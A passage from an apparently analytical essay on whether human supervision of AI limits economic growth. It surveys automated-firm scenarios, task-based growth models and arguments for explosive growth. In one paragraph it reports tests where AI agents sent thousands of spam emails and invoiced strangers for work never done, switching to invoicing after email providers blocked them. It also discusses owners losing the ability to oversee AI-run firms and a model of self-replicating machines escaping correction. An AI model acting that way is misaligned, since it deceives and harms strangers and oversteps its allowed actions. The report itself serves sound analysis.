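How much customers save when a firm drops review depends on review's share of the total cost. Removing a $30 review cuts the cost of a $100 job by 30%, but a $1,000 job by only 3%. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, imagines an insurer with no employees that charges half the usual premiums and settles claims in minutes. If an insurer pays out 65 cents of every dollar of premiums in claims, eliminating every other cost would cut premiums by only 35%. To halve premiums, it would also have to pay out less, for example by detecting more fraud, choosing safer customers or refusing valid claims.

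Customers can see price and speed when they buy, but they may not discover a fault until much later. This gives careless firms an advantage at first, though it may not last if customers can tell who was to blame. If a fault costs $1,000 to put right, and half of the affected customers leave, each of whom would have brought in $8,000 of future profit, the fault costs the firm an average of $5,000. A $30 review that prevents one fault in every hundred jobs is then worth $50 per job, so the firm that keeps it makes more money. The risk of losing trust gives firms the most reason to keep supervision where customers come back often and can recognise bad work. It gives them much less reason to protect strangers who receive spam or people whom a security flaw harms years later. Legal liability can also change what a fault costs the firm.

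### Firms with no human workers

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, worked with Erdil and Besiroglu on a picture of what competition might eventually produce, in *What fully automated firms will look like*. They imagine AI that can do basically anything a person can, and a firm in which it fills every job, including the managers' jobs. The advantages they list come from the fact that AI is software:

- The firm can copy its best engineer, manager or team as often as its computers allow.
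- A central AI can absorb what all the copies learn.
- The firm can spend more computing power on more valuable decisions, perhaps $100 billion a year on the chief executive's.
- It can make smaller, specialised versions for particular jobs.
- A successful firm can reproduce itself, whereas a human firm can't copy its culture and know-how into a new one.

If they are right, such a firm loses more by keeping a human manager than the hours spent on approvals. One person can't read every report or make every decision in a company of 200,000 people, but copies of one AI manager could. Patel also uses Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist to avoid the costs of buying everything on the market. If copies of an AI can coordinate at almost no cost, firms may grow much larger. He still expects profits and losses to keep them in check, since a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers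 want.

Patel describes the essay as speculative and is 25% sure that it is roughly right. One problem he raises is that shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI running their firm. They might have an off-switch but be unable to tell when to use it.

Supervision could decline even if rivals never decide to follow such firms. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history that its author doesn't offer as a prediction, describes this happening gradually. Experts supervise automated work closely at first, until AI takes over their management tasks too. Many companies that are slow to adopt AI go out of business in the 2030s because they can't match their competitors' prices. Most countries still require human directors, but the directors increasingly leave the work to AI.

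Tests with real money show that AI was far from able to run such firms in late 2026. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. They had sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had done, though the company voided the invoices. One model did most of the invoicing, which it began after email providers blocked its messages. Almost every agent paused itself for most of the test.

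A later test had stricter rules, including a ban on cold outreach. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs, a research group, gave three of the best models $1,000 for each of five businesses. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, though it sold nothing.

These results count against the idea that a firm could simply remove its staff today, but they are less informative about whether supervised firms would win. Many new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, and neither test compared the agents with similar agents working under human review. Agents may also do better with businesses that already have customers. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system running three businesses that Skyfall AI bought. Monthly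 revenue has grown by 127.7% at one, while at another it is still 3% below its level at purchase. These figures don't measure profit, though, and the first business might have grown under human managers too.

### Machines that make more machines

Autonomous firms may outcompete supervised ones for reasons other than giving people what they want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI-controlled machines make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine copies its own software onto the machines it makes. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and then switches to consumer goods. If a software error leads a machine to make 1.01 replacements on average, its descendants inherit the error and can slowly spread, leaving less for consumers.

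The market prevents this if buyers know exactly how each machine's software behaves, because machines that make too many copies sell for less. Firms then give those machines less electricity, and they die out. Ely and Szentes prove that even slight uncertainty can remove this protection. In their main case, buyers see only an imprecise measure of how many machines a machine's parent made.

Small excesses in the number of replacements a machine makes are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose the measure of this number can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely. A machine that makes 1.05 replacements produces a reading too high for any efficient machine 12.5% of the time. If buyers scrap all of its offspring whenever this happens, it leaves an average of 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 descendants, and its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 replacements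 produces such a reading only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves an average of about 1.005 descendants and its line spreads. In the model's only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing, even though total production is higher than in the efficient economy.

This is a warning about what competition can select for, not a forecast. At 1.005 descendants per generation, the faulty machines would take about 140 generations to double in number. People in the model can withhold electricity but can't rewrite the software, so no one can fix the fault. The proof also depends on the chance of a large measurement error tapering smoothly to zero. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers could catch the 1.01 machine 5% of the time, and it would die out.

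### What being outpaced means for the whole economy

Suppose that autonomous firms produce a tenth of an economy's output and grow by 30% a year, while supervised firms produce the rest and grow by 2%. The supervised part starts nine times as large, but the autonomous part gains on it by a factor of 1.3/1.02, or about 1.27, each year. It catches up after

ln 9 / ln(1.3/1.02) ≈ 9 years.

This calculation treats the two kinds of output as interchangeable. If they are not, the autonomous firms' products become cheaper as they become plentiful, and customers may spend less on them in total. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. With the CES formula and the same growth rates:

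| How easily one product replaces the other | Autonomous firms' share of spending after nine years | Growth of the whole economy in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| σ = 1 | 10% | 4.5% |
| σ = 2 | 25% | 8.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | 50% | 16% |

When σ is 0.5, autonomous firms' output grows ninefold relative to supervised firms' output, but its relative price falls to about 1/81 of its starting level, so autonomous firms' share of spending falls from 10% to 1.2%. Growth of the whole economy slows from 4.2% in the first year to 2.3% in the tenth.

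Substitution is usually much easier within an industry than between industries. Customers can switch from a supervised insurer to an autonomous one that offers the same cover, so the autonomous insurer could take nearly the whole market. After that, it can grow only as fast as demand for insurance, because insurance is a poor substitute for housing or medical care. Supervised systems could therefore lose one industry after another while the economy as a whole grows far more slowly than 30% a year.

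## The view that growth stays slow because some human tasks remain

A firm that stops checking its AI's output still needs people for whatever its machines can't do, perhaps rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. On this view, such work will keep growth slow for decades whether or not people supervise AI, and checking AI's output is only one example of it. The economists who hold this view don't think AI is weak. Jones, for example, writes that it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

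### Steady growth with ever fewer human tasks

Machines have been taking over human work for at least 200 years, yet American growth has stayed roughly steady for the last 150. Aghion and colleagues show how both can be true, using a model in which every task is essential (σ is below 1) and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year.

Imagine 100 people spread evenly over ten tasks. Machines take over five of the tasks, and everyone moves to the other five, which now have 20 people each instead of ten. Output rises, because these were the tasks holding it back, and the next round of automation has the same effect. In the long run,

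growth rate = fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year / (1 − σ).

If σ is 0.5 and the fraction is 1%, output grows by 2% a year. After 300 years people do only 5% of the original tasks, and growth is still 2%. In a simulation of this kind, Aghion and colleagues find that workers keep receiving about two thirds of all income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend only a third of their money on them.

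Growth stays this steady only if automation is the sole form of progress. In another simulation, Aghion and colleagues also let technology improve by 2% a year and set the pace of automation so that the owners of machines keep a constant share of income. Growth then keeps speeding up for 150 years, until they switch automation off. They say economists don't yet know enough about what drives automation to choose between such paths.

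A singularity is harder to reach, because as long as σ is below 1, machines have to do every task in either production or research. If they do all of production and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, though output stays finite at every date. If they do all of research, output becomes infinite at a finite date. People could still make all the goods in the second case, because Aghion and colleagues assume that new ideas raise workers' productivity without limit. This assumption doesn't fit people who check AI's work by reading it, because scientific advances don't make people read much faster.

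The requirement is weaker when σ is exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do half the production tasks and half the research tasks, and doubling the stock of ideas makes research about 41% more productive. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if the doubling also raises the output of goods by more than 41%.

### How much growth since 1950 came from automation

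Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Substituting one task for another is difficult. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, citing studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital.

Switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. If a job costs $100 either way in the year of the switch, and machines then improve 3.6% a year faster, twenty years later a machine will do for about $49 what would still cost $100 if a person did it.

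That 3.6% is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business between 1950 and 2023. They are explaining total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that remains after counting extra capital and labour. It grew by 1.2% a year, which they split up as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline covers people getting better at the tasks they do, along with every source of progress other than machines. It comes out at about zero. Jones and Tonetti find this less odd than it looks, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950. (The official figures already remove the effect of longer schooling.)

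They then work out what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950, about a third of the total. In reality, machines were doing 81% of tasks by 2023. Without that expansion, productivity growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%. The output of the 1950 tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of national income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, and further improvements would hardly have mattered.

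The loss is smaller in industries where Jones and Tonetti freeze automation later, in 1987. It is 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and 20% in computer manufacturing. In every case, growth still depended on machines taking on new tasks as well as improving at old ones. By this reasoning, AI will add little to growth if it only gets better at what software already does, but it could add a lot if it takes over people's remaining work.

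### The value of infinitely good software

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much richer an economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

They apply this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They count cognitive work as half of all pay, or a third of the economy.

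| | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| σ = 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| σ = 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These are one-time gains. Even the 19% would add less than 1% a year to growth if it took two decades to arrive.

Jones uses a similar calculation in his essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, reports his result as a 19% gain when AI replaces half the economy's inputs. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, so the published version seems to assume tighter bottlenecks than the March draft.

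Jones argues that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He sees the same pattern within single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work. But he expects Uber drivers' pay to fall if AI can do their whole job.

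### Two simulated futures

The calculation of one-time gains leaves out a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the extra output funds research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti add this loop to their model and simulate two scenarios. In one, machines keep improving at the pace they have kept across private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5% a year.

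If past trends continue, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady 2% growth. For the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need a person. After that, growth explodes if automation is complete, but falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, if some tasks always need a person. According to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, income becomes infinite in about two centuries with full automation.

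If all machines improve like computers, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti call this explosion "notably slow" and think the truth probably lies between these two extreme futures.

The fast-future simulation begins in 2020, when growth jumps at once from 2% to 4.2% a year. The United States had no such lasting jump, so the result is better read as infinite income within about 40 years of machines starting to improve at the simulated speed, rather than by a particular date.

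The figures also change between versions, and the drafts include a warning about this. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast future reaches 13% by 2040 instead of just under 10%. In the slow future, the gain in income by 2060 was 19% in his February slides, 13% in the March draft and 15% in May. None of these revisions turns slow growth into fast growth over the next few decades, but they're a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

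What separates the two futures in the long run is the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. They calculate it for the case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ).

Φ is 2.06 if all machines improve like computers and 0.95 if historical trends continue. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year. Growth eventually becomes extremely fast even in this slower case, but the economy takes well over a century to get near that rate. The 19% figure is also very sensitive to Φ, since it would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 49% if Φ were 0.98.

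Economists who forecast only the next decade disagree too. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and got 0.7 points, as Jones and Tonetti report. Over ten years, the first estimate would make people less than 1% richer and the second about 7% richer. In *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel add that AI can automate the search for new ideas as well as the production of goods and services. Even the higher estimate is far below explosive growth, though neither estimate covers AI that could do most of what people do.

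### If checking is the task that remains

The formula for infinite automation can also show how much human checking might hold growth back. Let checking be 10% of all tasks, with people doing everything at first, and let AI then become infinitely productive at the other 90%. With σ at 0.3, output rises by a factor of

(1 / 0.1)^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 2.7.

This keeps the amount of checking fixed. But the people who used to do the other 90% of the work now have nothing to do. If they all become checkers, there are ten times as many checkers. Since checking is the only thing limiting output, output also rises tenfold, to about 27 times its starting level.

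Jones and Tonetti derive their formula "assuming no other changes", so it leaves out this movement of people to the remaining tasks. They hold the output of those tasks at its old level to isolate the effect of removing some weak links. Letting everyone move raises the exponent by 1, from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). For software, this raises the gain from 0.9% to 2.9%, a small change in absolute terms. The omission matters far more when AI takes over most of the economy. Their simulations do include the movement, with people concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

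The table shows the results for three values of σ, with the annual growth that each would mean if the change took 20 years:

| | Checkers stay at 10% of workers | Everyone becomes a checker |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 1.8 times (3% a year) | 18 times (15% a year) |
| σ = 0.3 | 2.7 times (5% a year) | 27 times (18% a year) |
| σ = 0.5 | 10 times (12% a year) | 100 times (26% a year) |

The number of people who can become checkers therefore matters as much as σ. The right-hand column is based on the generous assumption that former drivers and cooks can check legal contracts or computer code as well as the experts already doing it. If σ is 0.3 and the number of checkers only doubles, output rises 5.4-fold, or about 9% a year for 20 years. Machines already do much of the economy's work, which also limits how many workers can move into checking. If workers receive two thirds of income and checking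 takes up 10% of spending, the number of checkers can rise less than sevenfold, and output at most about 18-fold.

On these assumptions, if checking makes up 10% of tasks, there can be no singularity, but growth could still be several times faster than today's. For growth to average 30% a year for 20 years, checking could make up no more than about 2.5% of tasks, even if everyone did it. If it made up 1%, output could rise 720-fold over those 20 years, or 39% a year. An economy could get below these thresholds by dropping checks or letting machines do more of them.

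Once everyone who can check AI's work is doing so, output can grow only as fast as the amount people can check. If the amount each person can check rose by 0.5% a year, the rate of improvement Jones and Tonetti assume for human work in general, growth would fall to that rate plus population growth. But better tools could let each person check 10% more every year without lowering standards, and the whole economy would grow by at least 10% a year. So whether oversight limits growth in the long run depends less on how much checking there is at the start than on whether AI keeps making human checkers faster.

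The weak-link argument also gives a reason to be careful about dropping checks. Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone could misuse AI that is brilliant at programming to hack the financial system long before AI has made the economy much richer. If he is right, removing a check against such an attack would increase the danger immediately but bring little benefit until AI can do the other human tasks too.

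### ChatGPT's estimates and a fixed list of tasks

Official statistics record how much firms spend on machines, but not which tasks the machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's research tool to list at least 100 tasks essential to each industry and to estimate what fraction of each was automated in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to calculate margins of error. Repetition will show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but not whether they are right.

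The results depend heavily on the automation rate. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, the productivity of human work rose by 2.3% a year after 1950. Part of that rise came from people concentrating on fewer tasks. This part equals the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). At ChatGPT's rate of 1.7% a year, it is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, which accounts for the whole rise. The baseline is then about zero, and nearly all productivity growth must come from machines. At half that rate, concentration would account for only 1.2 points, and the baseline would be 1.1%, almost as high as total productivity growth. The estimated advantage of machines would then fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

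Both figures are lower bounds on the advantage because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms first automated tasks with above-average labour costs. But if ChatGPT overestimated automation by a factor of two, the data would no longer show that most past growth came from automating new tasks. The result also depends on σ. The loss from freezing automation in 1950 falls from 87% of productivity growth to 57% if σ is 0.1, and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have declined.

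This uncertainty carries over to the forecasts. Jones and Tonetti give a second way to estimate Φ, from the automation rate and current growth. Halving the automation rate in that formula, with everything else fixed, lowers Φ from nearly 1 to 0.57 and forecast long-run growth from 19% to 1.3% a year.

Jones and Tonetti also use a fixed list of tasks. They told ChatGPT to include only tasks that existed in 1950, and they treat later inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti fixed the list because a new task in their model could add another weak link and lower output, whereas in reality people usually invent new tasks because they are useful.

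The fixed list of tasks could bias the forecasts in either direction. If AI creates a need for new kinds of oversight, the model leaves out a human bottleneck. But firms can also eliminate a task without automating it. Film studios once had to print reels and ship them to every cinema, until digital files removed the task. A firm that redesigned its work around AI might need far fewer approvals, handovers and meetings, and the model leaves that out too.

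### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

Some critics think AI differs too much from earlier machines for past automation to be a good guide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) writes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He suggests several changes but doesn't build a model with them, which he says would be much harder.

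Coey's most persuasive point is that innovators don't treat all tasks alike. In the model, research adds to a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. In reality, the more a bottleneck costs, the more a firm can earn by removing it. If house wiring became the main obstacle to growth, engineers and investors would turn to wiring robots. This would shorten the long tail of human tasks that makes growth so slow in the simulations. Redirecting innovation wouldn't help with work that people want another person to do, such as playing professional sport.

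He also proposes adding "digital workers" as a separate input, since AI increasingly does whole jobs in software engineering. This may change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti's machines can already replace people completely at a task, and the computers that run AI count as machines. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they took over human tasks faster, or if firms could add them more quickly than they add other machines.

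Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas get harder to find, so that each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces only a quarter as many new ones. Coey also suggests that AI could ease this problem by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If research instead produced half as many new ideas after each doubling, Φ in the slow future would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the time until output becomes infinite, 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth), gives more than a century. For growth to explode within a few decades, machines would also have to take over human tasks much faster than they have so far.

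The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and thinks that Jones and Tonetti's model would give similar figures with faster automation. The main disagreement is over when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this by around 2030 and interprets the slow-growth scenario as delaying it until the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they reflect little of the effect of recent AI.

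The forecast would require much faster automation than in the past. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To cut that to 1% in four years, machines would have to take over about half of the remaining tasks every year, compared with 1.7% a year since 1950 and about 4% a year in computer manufacturing. The blogger's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. Most of it comes from software, where an agent can easily try again and automatic tests can check whether it has succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how soon a robot could do a job like rewiring an old building.

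The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is only partly right, because σ describes every bottleneck, including those that don't involve people. The blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and if other inputs can't easily replace energy, a shortage will hold back a fully automated economy in the same way.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly machines will take over the remaining human tasks. That can't be resolved with Jones and Tonetti's figures for past automation if AI doesn't follow past trends.

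AI could change a great deal even if total output grows slowly. Coey (2025) argues that the Baumol effect can hold down overall growth while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. Jones himself believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

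## The view that the remaining bottlenecks will be automated and growth will explode

People who hold this view expect growth to explode within decades or sooner. They agree that one slow task can hold back a whole economy, but they see no essential task that only a person could ever do. Even in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, though income takes about two centuries to become infinite. Clancy and Besiroglu write in *The Great Inflection?* that many people who work on AI expect very dramatic change, while many economists doubt that AI could raise growth so much.

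### An economy that can buy more workers

Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on the idea that AI could let businesses buy labor as well as machines. A farm with money to spare can buy a second tractor now, but someone has to drive it. Once every worker has enough machines, extra ones add little. If AI could do every kind of work, with robots for the physical part, the farm could buy an automated driver along with the tractor.

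Growth also depends on new ideas, which make existing machines and workers more productive. Let r be the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. As long as production needs people, and a constant share of them do all the research,

long-run growth per person = r × population growth / labour's share of income.

If the population stops growing, income per person eventually stops growing too. Now suppose that machines do all the work. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more of every kind of machine, including machine workers. Then

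growth of output = (β + r) × growth of machines and research.

The equation no longer includes population. If doubling every factory and office would double output, β is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, from an estimate for the American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. With these values, expanding machines and research by 10% raises output by about 13%. If the economy keeps saving the same share of its output, it can expand them by 10.3% next time, and by more after that. Growth keeps speeding up as long as β + r is more than 1, so β only has to be above 0.68.

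Erdil and Besiroglu think this theory fits history fairly well. For most of recorded history, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. Growth stopped speeding up in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed. They acknowledge that some economists see institutions as the deeper cause.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects that this conclusion follows trivially from fragile assumptions, since growth fades if β is even slightly below 1. That is true of an economy without new ideas, but with r at 0.32, β can be somewhat below 1 without growth fading. The article's better objection is that r may not stay at 0.32 when the economy adds huge numbers of AI researchers. If r fell to 0.1, β would have to be above 0.9 for growth to explode.

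### The price of a machine worker

The condition on β and r shows whether growth accelerates, but not how soon it reaches 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore also work out how fast an economy could grow just by buying machine workers, with no new ideas at all. If it saves a share s of its output, and a machine worker costs c dollars,

growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7.

They estimate c by assuming that AI needs as much computation as a human brain. They use Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. With 2023 chips, c comes to about $15,000 per worker. An economy that saves 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation, growth would be 6% a year.

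This calculation treats wear and tear as negligible, which seems to be a serious mistake. The $15,000 looks like the cost of one year's work, because Erdil and Besiroglu divide the cost of a chip and its electricity by all the computation it does in three years. A machine worker that lasts three years would cost about $40,000, and a third of these workers would wear out every year. With a 20% saving rate, the economy couldn't replace the ones that wore out. Growth of 30% would require computing to become about six times cheaper. That would take between six and seven years if hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

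The argument therefore depends on chips being cheaper than they were in 2023, though not impossibly cheap. Robots would add to the cost, and a rush to buy chips could raise chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves don't strongly endorse the calculation.

### When one kind of research speeds up another

Davidson and colleagues study an economy in which several sectors do research and each can use the others' discoveries. They identify two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector help research in another. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which in turn help people write better software. In the economic loop, discoveries raise output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the fact that new ideas get harder to find.

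A simple example shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 6% improvement in software and 5% in chips, while a 10% improvement in chips leads to a further 6% in chips and 5% in software. Progress in software alone would die out, because each round of improvement would be only 60% as large as the last. But if both sectors start with a 10% improvement, both improve by 11% in the next round and 12.1% in the one after.

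Automation strengthens the loops because better technology can do more of the research. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5% is a modest requirement, but automating all software research is a demanding one. If a few human researchers were still needed, whether the singularity occurred would depend on how much they slowed the rest of the research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the boost to the wider economy also depends on whether people deploy the new intelligence throughout it. A laboratory could automate its own research while hospitals and builders changed little.

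### Nine objections and their ratings

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine reasons why growth might not explode even if AI could do most or all work. They rate each reason as either "unlikely" (a 10–33% chance) or "very unlikely" (1–10%) to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would need lasting worldwide cooperation, despite huge gains from breaking ranks | 10–33% |
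| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold | 10–33% |
| Some tasks take very long to automate | Delays of 30 to 40 years are about the longest plausible, and the last tasks add the most | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past GDP estimates show little bias | 10–33% |
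| Research becomes too difficult | Adding machine workers could still bring fast growth | 1–10% |
| People prefer human-made goods | These goods are too small a part of the economy | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | The economy is still very far from those limits | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's reply about regulation relies partly on history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but people smuggled them out anyway. This is weak evidence about whether a government can restrain its own industries' use of AI, because Britain was trying to keep other countries from using machines that it used freely itself. Their other comparison is with nuclear weapons. Treaties have slowed the spread of these weapons but not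 stopped it.

Land and energy seem sufficient for many years of explosive growth, but not for output to become infinite. If the economy grew by 30% a year and used resources no more efficiently than it does now, it would run out of land to build on after about 16 years and energy after about 26.

This view differs most clearly from that of the economists who expect slow growth in its reply about slow automation. Suppose AI takes over 1% of today's human tasks every year and becomes infinitely productive at them, while people move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5, the first step raises output by 2%. Going from 50% of tasks left for people to 49% raises it by 4%, from 10% to 9% by 23%, and from 5% to 4% by 56%. Growth explodes near the end because each step removes a larger fraction of the remaining bottleneck. In the steady path that Aghion and colleagues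 describe, machines instead take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, so they never reach the last one. No economy has come close to automating every task, so past automation can't show which pattern AI will follow near the end.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33–66%, if AI can do nearly all work. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. But if each objection they rate "unlikely" has a 20% chance of being right, each "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance, and the objections are independent, the chance that all nine are wrong is only about 27%, which is below their range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together. For instance, if AI is extremely good at solving problems, it will find ways around several bottlenecks at once. This is plausible, but they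 don't estimate how large the effect is.

Erdil and Besiroglu changed little between the 2023 version of their review and its 2024 revision, and kept the same ratings and verdict. They first wrote that most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, and now write that the objections don't decisively rule out explosive growth. The revised summary also names land, energy and capital as reasons for caution. In both versions, they put the odds of widespread automation *followed by* explosive growth this century at about even. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the first version, puts them at perhaps slightly better than even. These odds are consistent with a 33–66% chance of explosive growth once automation has happened only if the chance of widespread automation is at least 75% or so.

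### Carl Shulman's answer to the Baumol objection

The researcher Carl Shulman regards the Baumol effect as the biggest objection economists raise. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he replies that many versions of the objection rest on an unstated assumption that AI can't learn every job a person can. For example, someone may say that even with brilliant AI scientists, a company still needs marketing, management and entrepreneurs. Shulman answers that people learn these jobs, so AI that can learn any job a person can will do them too. He says that several capable economists turned out to be imagining AI that couldn't do many human jobs, and that some changed their minds after considering AI that could.

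Shulman also explains why computers haven't already made growth explode. When the amount of computing doubled in the past, the computer industry's revenue rose by only about a fifth of a doubling. Computers were very good at arithmetic, but more arithmetic was of little use when everything else stayed the same. Doubling a country's population roughly doubles its output once people have had time to build more factories and homes, because people can do all the jobs. Shulman expects computing to become more like population as it takes over more kinds of work. If he is right, the extra revenue from each doubling of computing should rise well before growth explodes.

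This argument is a good answer to the claim that AI will do everything except manage. It doesn't settle disagreements about timing, such as whether robots will rewire houses in 2030 or 2060, or cover jobs that customers want a person to do even though a machine could do them better.

For this last case, Shulman considers a robot nanny that would be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children and never lose its temper. If incomes were fairly equal, parents would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of a human nanny's care, and he thinks few would choose to. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on human providers for 5–10% of today's tasks. With their preferred σ of 0.7 for consumers, output could still rise about 2,000- to 20,000-fold. Both answers depend on guesses about how people would make a choice they have never had.

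### Work that growth needs and work that it doesn't

An economy could also keep some human jobs without slowing down. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work without human input or guidance, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, then distinguishes two kinds of work:

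- **Bottleneck work** has to expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to keep growing. His examples include energy production, logistics and science.
- **Supplementary work** can stay the same while output grows without limit, and its price doesn't keep rising. His examples include hospitality, arts and crafts, and customer support.

He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If some of it were still done only by people, its price would rise as the economy grew, until it became cheaper to use computers. Supplementary work never becomes valuable enough to guarantee that it will be automated, so people may keep some of it. Their pay can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace them, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

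Restrepo doesn't get a singularity, however. When AI does research as well as production, long-run growth in his model is

growth of output = (1 + r) × growth of computing power.

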